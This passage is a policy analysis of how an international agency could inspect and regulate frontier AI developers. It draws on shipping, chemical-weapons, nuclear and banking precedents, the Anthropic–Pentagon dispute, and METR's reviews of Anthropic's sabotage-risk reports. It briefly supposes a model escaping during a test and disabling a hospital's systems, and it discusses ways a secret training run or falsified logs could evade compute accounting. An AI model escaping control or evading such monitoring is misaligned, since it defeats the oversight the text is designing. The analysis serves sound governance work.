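A shipowner who moves a ship's registration from Greece to Liberia is still subject to the same safety conventions, since both countries have joined them. In seabed mining, a company has tried to leave the international system. The Vancouver-based Metals Company held exploration rights from the International Seabed Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining, and in April 2025 the company applied to the United States for permits instead, under a 1980 American law on mining in international waters. The United States never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and President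 Trump had just ordered officials to speed up such permits.

NOAA, the US ocean agency, has since moved the application forward, publishing it in August 2026 (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had certified an exploration application without giving the public the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Others are following, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which passed an early stage of the same process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest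 U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

If the United States grants the permit, it will not owe the duties of a sponsoring state. Other countries could still act as a check, as ports do in shipping. The convention prohibits its members from recognizing mining rights that a company obtains outside it, so they could refuse to import or process the metal. The Metals Company has tested processing in Japan, which is a member. A frontier developer whose home state stayed out of an AI treaty would be in a similar position without having to move.

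### What could serve as a port for AI

A large market is the closest equivalent to a port today. The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model sold in Europe wherever its developer is based, and the European Commission can demand information, fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. Trager and colleagues propose bans on imports from uncertified countries, which would work similarly. But a port inspector sees the whole ship before it sails again, while a market regulator usually sees only the finished model, and users may still be able to reach a banned model online.

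A data centre is a better place to inspect training. The 20,000-chip run described earlier would take 145 days, and the developer could not easily move it once it began. A cloud provider could refuse to start a run without proof of a licence, as a port can refuse entry, but a developer that owns its data centre would be inspecting itself. Chip suppliers have influence over both kinds of data centre, though mainly when the owner wants more chips. The United States leads in cloud computing and chip design, so other governments could not use either against American developers for long without American help.

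Bans would also be harder to enforce on AI models than on ships, because a ship keeps its identification number, while a developer can rename a model, retrain it or use its answers to train another one. A ban should therefore apply to the developer and its parent company as well as to the model. Customers can also hide their identity by renting chips through a shell company, much as a ship does by flying a false flag.

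The ranking formula would not transfer to AI, because each country has too few developers. Suppose an agency inspected eight American developers twice a year. After three years it would have 48 inspections, and the United States would go on the black list only after 7 serious failures and on the white list only if there were none. A country with three developers would have 18 inspections, fewer than the 30 needed for a Paris ranking. The agency would do better to publish what it found at each company.

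### Have AI developers moved?

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters abroad to escape safety rules. The documented moves had other motives. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury asked questions about American investment in it. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, and China's commerce ministry soon announced a review of the sale, so China still claimed authority over the company after the move. HeyGen, a video company that, like Manus, does not train frontier models, had earlier moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles.

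AI developers have more often threatened to leave a jurisdiction, or kept a product out of it, than actually moved. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 Meta chose not to release Llama models that process images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Meta's decision resembles a ship avoiding a strict port, since people elsewhere could still use the models.

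The closest AI equivalent to a ship changing flags is moving a training run abroad while the company stays where it is. Chinese developers did this in Southeast Asia because of American export controls, and there is no sign that they also wanted to avoid Chinese safety rules. Predictions that a strict licensing law would drive developers to the Gulf are speculation. Moving a whole company would mean persuading researchers to emigrate and might put its chip supply at risk. American developers have had little reason to try, since no federal law requires a licence to train. If one did, a developer could move its training abroad much more easily than its staff, so the law would need to cover a company's training runs in every country.

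## Developers owned or directed by the state

Some AI developers are not separate from the state, so an agency cannot choose between regulating one and regulating the other. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. An international agency that inspected it directly would be inspecting part of the UAE, but if the agency left the job to national regulators, a government would be supervising itself. Other developers are legally private, but a government owns some of their shares, buys their models for its army or can order them to work for it.

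The rules of attribution determine whether a developer's acts count as the state's own. They matter to an agency because a government can greatly influence a developer without being responsible for what it does. They do not limit which developers an agency may inspect, since a treaty can cover any developer its members choose.

### State organs, public powers and instructions

The International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in its 2001 articles. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat the main ones as customary law.

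Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies and city governments. Anything they do in an official capacity, including commercial work such as selling a chatbot, is an act of the state. Under Article 7, this is true even if officials exceed their authority or disobey orders.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that have some governmental authority by law. If a railway company has police powers, an arrest by its guards is an act of the state, but the sale of a ticket is not. Similarly, if a law authorized a developer to license other companies' models, the licensing decisions would be the state's acts, but the developer's own training runs would not.

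Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions or control must relate to the particular act that broke the law.

Suppose a model escapes during a test and shuts down a foreign hospital's computers. If a state institute ran the test, its conduct counts as the state's, even if the staff ignored their own safety rules. If a private company ran the test for commercial reasons, the hospital's government could only argue that the company's home state had failed to prevent the harm. The case is less clear if a company ran the test on a defence ministry's orders. If the orders were lawful but the company carried them out unlawfully, its conduct would not normally count as the state's. But if ministry officials controlled the test itself, the conduct would count as the state's even if the company disregarded one of their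 instructions.

### Effective control

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses. The contras' heavy dependence on American money was not enough, because Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

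The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) describes a much graver case, in which the court applied the same test. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers. The judges asked whether the killers had acted in "complete dependence" on Belgrade, as mere instruments, and found that they had some autonomy. They then asked whether Belgrade had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation where the violations occurred. Bosnia had not proved this, so the judges did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but they held that Serbia had broken a separate duty to try to prevent it.

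A war crimes tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility. That test would make it easier to hold a government responsible for a developer whose research it had financed and helped plan.

Ownership does not amount to effective control, because a company is legally separate from its shareholders even when the shareholder is a state. After Iran's 1979 revolution, a tribunal heard American companies' claims against Iran. In one case it did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did hold a state responsible in other cases, where the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result. A government could therefore own every share in an AI developer and still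 not be responsible for a reckless test the developer ran.

### From government laboratories to private companies

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute is at the state end of the scale. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. This is almost four times the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Under their scheme, the UAE would have issued the licence to its own institute.

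Some state-backed AI companies are legally separate from their governments but chaired by senior officials. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. G42 has private investors, including Microsoft, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. An agency that wrote to G42's chairman would therefore still be dealing with the Emirati state.

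Most Chinese developers are private, but the state is involved in them to varying degrees. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised money in 2025 from funds owned by several Chinese cities. A state-backed investor bought only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 but gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, which may give it more influence than a larger stake without a board seat. Governments can also restrict a company without owning any of it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the law would apply to an international agency, so a treaty would have to settle the point.

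In the United States, OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each won one of the same size in July. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might also take stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A month later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that Sam Altman suggested other leading developers do the same. A 5% holding would fall far short of effective control, but the government would own part of the companies it was supposed to regulate.

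Governments can use emergency powers to direct a company even if they own no shares in it and have no contracts with it. The Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in 2025. A future president could use the same law to collect information for an international agency, or to direct a developer's work towards the military.

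### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use this law against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

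On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

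Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply not buy a product that didn't meet its needs.

The Pentagon replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations, and claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on its product.

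Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different statutes, and the company challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic had secret access to models in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. A week later the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted a senior official, Emil Michael, insisting that the designation still stood.

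On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once blocked tasks for government users. A disagreement about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Katsas's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. Lin had interpreted similar evidence differently, noting that refusals at a public health agency involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it did not object to the overseas operation.

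The statute in Lin's case also concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington on whether Anthropic met that statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November,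 so the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that the United States did not control it in the sense of Article 8. Developers that accepted the Pentagon's terms are not necessarily under state control either, since what soldiers do with a model is the army's act, whoever built it. Conflicting orders would be a harder problem for an agency. If international rules had required Anthropic to keep its two restrictions, it would have risked the same punishment by obeying. A treaty should therefore forbid governments from penalizing a developer for following the agency's rules.

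### Whom the agency would notify and what it could inspect

| Developer | Are its acts the state's? | Whom the agency should notify | Main obstacle to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institute | Generally yes | The government, through an office outside the institute | The government would be supervising itself |
| State-owned company | Only if it uses public powers or the state directs the act | The company and the national regulator | The regulator may answer to the company's owner |
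| Private company with state investors | As for a state-owned company | The company and the national regulator | Limits on data and staff travel |
| Military contractor | Usually not, but the army's use of the model is | The company about training, the state about military use | Classified information |
| Company under an emergency order | What the order requires it to do | The company and the government that gave the order | The order itself may be secret |

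State immunity protects a government from other countries' courts. It could stop an agency from collecting a fine, though it would not block inspectors whom the state had agreed by treaty to admit. If the UAE refused to pay a fine for a violation by its institute, the agency would have to find Emirati state property abroad, and courts generally let creditors seize only property that a government uses commercially. State-owned companies have less protection, since most countries deny immunity for commercial dealings. China long favoured absolute immunity but adopted this approach in a law that took effect in 2024. An AI treaty could require members to waive immunity for any state body that trains frontier models.

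Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. A safeguard recorded risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A developer in that position could not tell an international agency how the military was using its model, even if it reported everything it knew. Only the government could do that, and it would probably refuse. The agency could still ask the developer about training and tests before delivery, unless the developer did that work under a classified contract.

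### Relabelling a civilian project as military

The United States and China are very unlikely to let international inspectors examine their military AI, so any treaty they join will probably exempt it. A government could then protect a favoured developer by calling its work military. Suppose inspectors ask to see a company's safety tests partway through a training run. Its government signs a small defence contract with the company, declares the run a military project and sends the inspectors away. After the run, the company sells the model to the public.

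National courts might not stop this. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk. Lin was more sceptical, writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she was protecting a company that had sued its government. A company that benefited from the military label would have no reason to sue, and an international agency might not have the right to.

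Port inspections are a useful precedent because they exempt ships based on what they do rather than who owns them. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are exempt, but an inspector can detain a state-owned tanker carrying oil for sale. Similarly, the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems only if their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, and a system loses the exemption if it is also used for civilian purposes. If a treaty applied this test to training runs, a general-purpose model that its developer meant to sell would remain under inspection even if its first customer was an army.

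Governments could still be dishonest about their plans, so the treaty would need a procedure for claiming the exemption. The standard nuclear inspection agreement has one, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the agreement does not prohibit, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil has been negotiating such an arrangement for a submarine since 2022. An AI treaty could likewise require a government claiming the exemption to declare the number of chips and the dates of the run, and to submit the model for testing before any civilian release.

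The nuclear procedure works partly because inspectors can measure the material that comes back. A developer can copy model weights without losing the original, and can use a secret model's answers to train a public one. The agency would therefore also need to ask the developer where its civilian models came from, and to treat any model built from a military one as civilian.

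## Inspecting companies with their government's consent

Certifying national regulators would keep international inspectors out of companies. Some treaties bind only states, but each member agrees in advance to let an agency's inspectors into private sites on its territory. The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, has worked this way since 1997 and has inspected far more private companies than an AI agency would need to.

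### An inspection of a chemical plant

Suppose a plant in northern England makes 20 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Each year the company reports its production to the British authorities, which declare it to the OPCW. Plants that make more than 10 tonnes a year can be inspected, and British law requires the company to let the inspectors in. The UK government's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes what happens next.

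An algorithm selects sites based on their apparent risk and the date of their last inspection. British plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, such as this one, can expect a visit every three or four years. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and officials phone the company immediately. The most dangerous sites get 24 hours' notice. Ordinary chemical plants, which make none of the listed chemicals but have equipment that could, get 120 hours.

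Two to four inspectors fly in from The Hague. The British government has already accepted each of them and could have refused. Officials meet them at the airport and check their passports, written orders and equipment. Two civil servants and a scientist from the Porton Down defence laboratory escort the team to the plant and stay throughout the inspection. Managers brief the inspectors on the site for up to three hours. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, look for signs of undeclared nerve or blister agents, and sometimes take samples. They have up to 96 hours at this plant, but only 24 at an ordinary chemical plant.

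A company may worry that the inspectors will learn a valuable process. The solution is managed access, which sets agreed limits on an inspection so that inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets. The convention lists techniques such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and testing samples only for the presence of listed chemicals. Such a test can show that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for the ink. If the government withholds access to something, it must try to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

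The team writes up its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The government can comment on the final report before it goes to the OPCW's director-general. If something remains unexplained, the director-general asks the government, not the company, about it and can take the matter to the Executive Council of 41 member states.

### What the inspectors have found

The OPCW can inspect roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025, including 130 at ordinary chemical plants. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but the director-general warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries may prevent it from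 completing the 2026 plan.

Routine inspections mostly confirm what governments have declared, and the usual problems are clerical, such as a plant reporting the wrong quantity. The UK government recorded no unresolved issues from its five inspections in 2025. No routine industrial inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. This is only weak evidence that no such programmes existed, because inspectors normally visit the sites that governments tell them about.

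Syria exploited that weakness after joining the convention in 2013. It gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals but hid the rest of its programme. The OPCW never managed to verify that the declaration was complete, and now believes more than 100 locations may have been involved. Even the new government's cooperation has not always been enough. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the OPCW's visit until January 2026, when Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

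The convention has a stronger tool for such cases, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, with 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it. Yet by late 2025 no state had requested one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI agency should therefore be able to choose undeclared sites to inspect without waiting for one government to accuse another.

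### Nuclear safeguards and the American exclusion

Nuclear inspections began as a check on records. A state without nuclear weapons keeps an account of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare it with what they can measure. They also seal containers and install cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb, partly in buildings at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA had been checking declared material and had missed the undeclared work nearby.

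Its response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that more than 140 countries have brought into force. These countries report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. They also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, but can limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, an arrangement called managed access.

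The United States did not have to accept IAEA inspections, because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires them only in countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan complained during the negotiations that inspections would burden their industries and expose their secrets while American competitors were exempt. President Johnson therefore offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants too. The American version of the Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, excludes activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities those are. The IAEA inspects only a few American sites.

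An AI treaty with a similar exclusion would have to state whether it covers a whole data centre or only the machines doing military work, because a public chatbot and a military planning tool can run on identical chips. Excluding the whole data centre would prevent inspectors from seeing any civilian training there.

### Warrants for American companies

The US Constitution also limits what a treaty can promise. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm who had refused to admit a federal safety inspector without a warrant. But the court made such warrants fairly easy to get. The government can obtain one by showing that it chose the business under a neutral general plan, even if it has no evidence that the business broke a rule.

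Congress followed this approach for chemical inspections. Under the 1998 act that implements the convention, officials first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, officials can ask a magistrate judge for a warrant. They need only an administrative warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's* for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

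Under an AI treaty, scheduled or random inspections would therefore be much easier to carry out in the United States than inspections based on suspicion. If China's intelligence service told the agency about a secret training run in Nevada, American officials would have to persuade a judge to allow the inspection, perhaps without being able to show where the tip came from. Frequent routine inspections would make such tips less important.

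The Supreme Court lets officials inspect a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant. In 2015 it refused to treat hotels this way, and AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels. Congress could instead make consent to inspection a condition of a licence to train large models, though developers might challenge that too.

### What inspectors would check at a developer

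An AI inspection could follow the same steps. A developer would declare its chips, large training runs, models and safety tests to its government, which would pass the declaration to the agency. Inspectors would then check each part of the declaration with a different method.

| Declared item | How inspectors could check it | What they would not need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Count chips, fit seals and cameras | What the chips are computing |
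| Training runs | Compare logs with chip-hours, and repeat samples of the work | The full code and data |
| Models and test results | Run agreed tests on a secured machine | The weights |
| Safety procedures and incidents | Read logs and interview staff | Unrelated research and customers' data |

Counting chips is the easiest check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, if governments let them into data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet.

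Finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This method is much better at catching frontier-scale runs than small ones. The 20,000-chip data centre in the earlier example has about 175 million chip-hours in a year. A secret run of 10^24 operations, the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues proposed, would need only about 700,000 of them, or 0.4%, and breakdowns and idle time could easily account for more than that. A secret run of 10^26 operations would need about 70 million chip-hours, or 40% of the total, which would be very difficult to hide.

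The register could also be false. Inspectors could test it by choosing a few entries and repeating part of the work in a small data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code. No such centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call building one a tall order. A determined government could also design code and data to fool a partial repeat, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems researchers must solve. In the meantime, developers could regularly send the agency a digital fingerprint of their logs, which would let it detect any later change without seeing the contents. A developer given 48 hours' notice would then have little chance to alter its logs undetected, although it could still leave something out from the start.

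Inspectors could test a model in a protected area of a chip, where only code approved by both sides can run. The developer would load the weights, the agency would load its test, and neither could read the other's material. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model was the one the developer uses, for example by comparing fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even a perfectly secure test might miss a dangerous ability.

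Inspectors can find problems in a company's logs that they would miss by visiting its machines. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on chats with contractors for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If Anthropic had declared to an agency that it used such filters, the declaration would have been true but incomplete. An inspector who compared it with the logs might have found the gap much sooner.

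Engineers may be reluctant to report a problem in front of their manager and a government escort, so the agency would need the right to interview them alone.

Thorough inspections would take a manageable amount of staff time. The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days for its 200 industrial inspections in 2024, or about 11 each (OPCW, 2025). If an AI agency visited twelve developers four times a year and used ten times as many inspector-days per visit, it would need about 5,300 a year, roughly 2.4 times the OPCW's total for industrial inspections. Visits to separate data centres would add to this.

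### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a much more demanding system. MIRI, a Californian group, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

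The agreement would bind only states. Members would impose national bans on training and on some research, and a company that broke the rules would answer to its own government. But inspections would take place at the sites that hold the chips, including private data centres. Members would prohibit any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that could partly replace the inspectors.

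Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply to many universities and small firms as well as frontier developers. At the speed assumed earlier, sixteen chips could reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10^24. The low limit makes sense if the aim is to stop someone from combining many small clusters into one large run. It would also require monitoring far more places than a safety agency would need to monitor if it dealt only with the leading companies.

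Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. They accept the risk of leaks because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. A government that wants safer AI development, but not a halt, has less reason to accept that risk.

### What METR has seen at Anthropic

No treaty yet gives anyone a right to inspect a frontier developer, but some developers voluntarily let outsiders review their evidence. The evaluation group METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work or cause harm on their own. Other companies have since allowed similar reviews, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report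 (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the report left out no information from the companies that was important to its conclusions.

METR has still been critical of a company that gave it access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

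In March 2026 Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. The review also covered what Anthropic had redacted from the public version. The public cannot read the redacted passages, so it has to rely on METR's judgment of whether they matter.

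METR can see such material only with the company's permission, and a developer with more to hide could refuse. Under a treaty, every developer in a member state would have to give inspectors comparable access, and inspectors could criticize a developer without risking their future access.

### Would inspectors spread secrets?

Anthropic would find it much harder to admit a team that included Chinese officials than one from METR, an American non-profit. It would be reasonable for the company to worry about espionage. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked next to the OPCW's headquarters. The OPCW still faces attacks, and blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the roughly five months to March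 2026. If an AI agency kept copies of models in its own offices, major intelligence services would try to steal them.

Companies' secrets are safest if the agency never holds copies of them. Congress took this approach with chemicals when it barred inspectors from sending samples from American plants to laboratories abroad. An AI law could similarly require all testing to take place on the developer's premises, using equipment that stays there, so that the agency takes away only the results. The 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets companies seek compensation from the US government if OPCW staff leak their trade secrets, which gives American officials a financial reason to escort inspectors carefully.

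These measures protect weights better than training methods, because officials can stop an inspector from taking a file but not from remembering a technique. The agency could bar inspectors from working for a developer for several years after they leave, but it could not stop them from talking to their own governments. This risk is another reason to leave training code to national regulators, though the agency might then miss a danger visible only in the code.

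Rival governments have accepted inspectors at a sensitive private site before. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years outside a factory in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company made rocket motors. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no general right to see what happened inside the factory. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly monitor the chips that enter and leave and limit the data that flows in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group could run a model to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could enforce this limit without reading any of the developer's code.

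## Companies that answer directly to an international body

European Union officials can demand an explanation directly from a company. By contrast, when OPCW inspectors find something they cannot explain at a chemical plant, their director-general raises it with the government. The EU and its sister organization Euratom are much more powerful than most international bodies, but states created both by treaty. Together they regulate companies directly in at least three fields that bear on AI.

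| | Euratom | European Central Bank | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Operators of civil nuclear plants | About 110 of the largest banking groups, in 21 countries | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market |
| Source of power | 1957 treaty | 2013 EU regulation | 2024 AI Act |
| Information | Plant designs and accounts of nuclear material | Whatever supervision requires | Documents and answers on request, and reports of serious incidents from the most powerful models' providers |
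| Inspection | Entry to plants | Entry to offices | Access to models, including weights and code |
| Heaviest penalties | Loss of nuclear material | Loss of licence, or a fine of up to 10% of turnover | Removal from the market, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Nuclear operators under Euratom

Six countries, including France and West Germany, founded Euratom to develop nuclear power together. Its treaty puts duties on whoever runs a nuclear installation. The operator must describe the plant to the European Commission, which acts for Euratom, and keep records of its nuclear material. Commission inspectors compare the records with what is in the plant, and may question anyone who handles the material. If someone refuses to admit them, the Commission can ask for an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must rule within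 three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards.

Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission can warn a nuclear operator, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. The treaty does not provide for fines. The Commission has rarely imposed sanctions. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German manufacturer, under administration for shipping enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision. In 2006 it formally warned the operator of Britain's Sellafield site about poor accounting of nuclear material.

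Euratom exempts only material meant for defence, so its inspectors also check civil plants in France, which has nuclear weapons. Governments accepted these inspections partly because Western Europe depended on the United States for enriched uranium in the 1950s, and the Americans insisted on controls. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom do the checking, which European governments preferred to having American inspectors in their plants.

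### Large banks under the European Central Bank

Until 2014 each euro country supervised its own banks. During the euro crisis, governments were reluctant to put shared money into banks that another country's supervisors had failed to control. In June 2012 the euro area's leaders therefore agreed that its rescue fund could support banks directly only once there was a single supervisor. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014.

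A joint team supervises each large bank. An ECB official leads the team, and national authorities supply much of its staff, so the ECB did not have to replace their expertise. If national law requires a warrant for an inspection, the judge may check that the ECB's decision is genuine and that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

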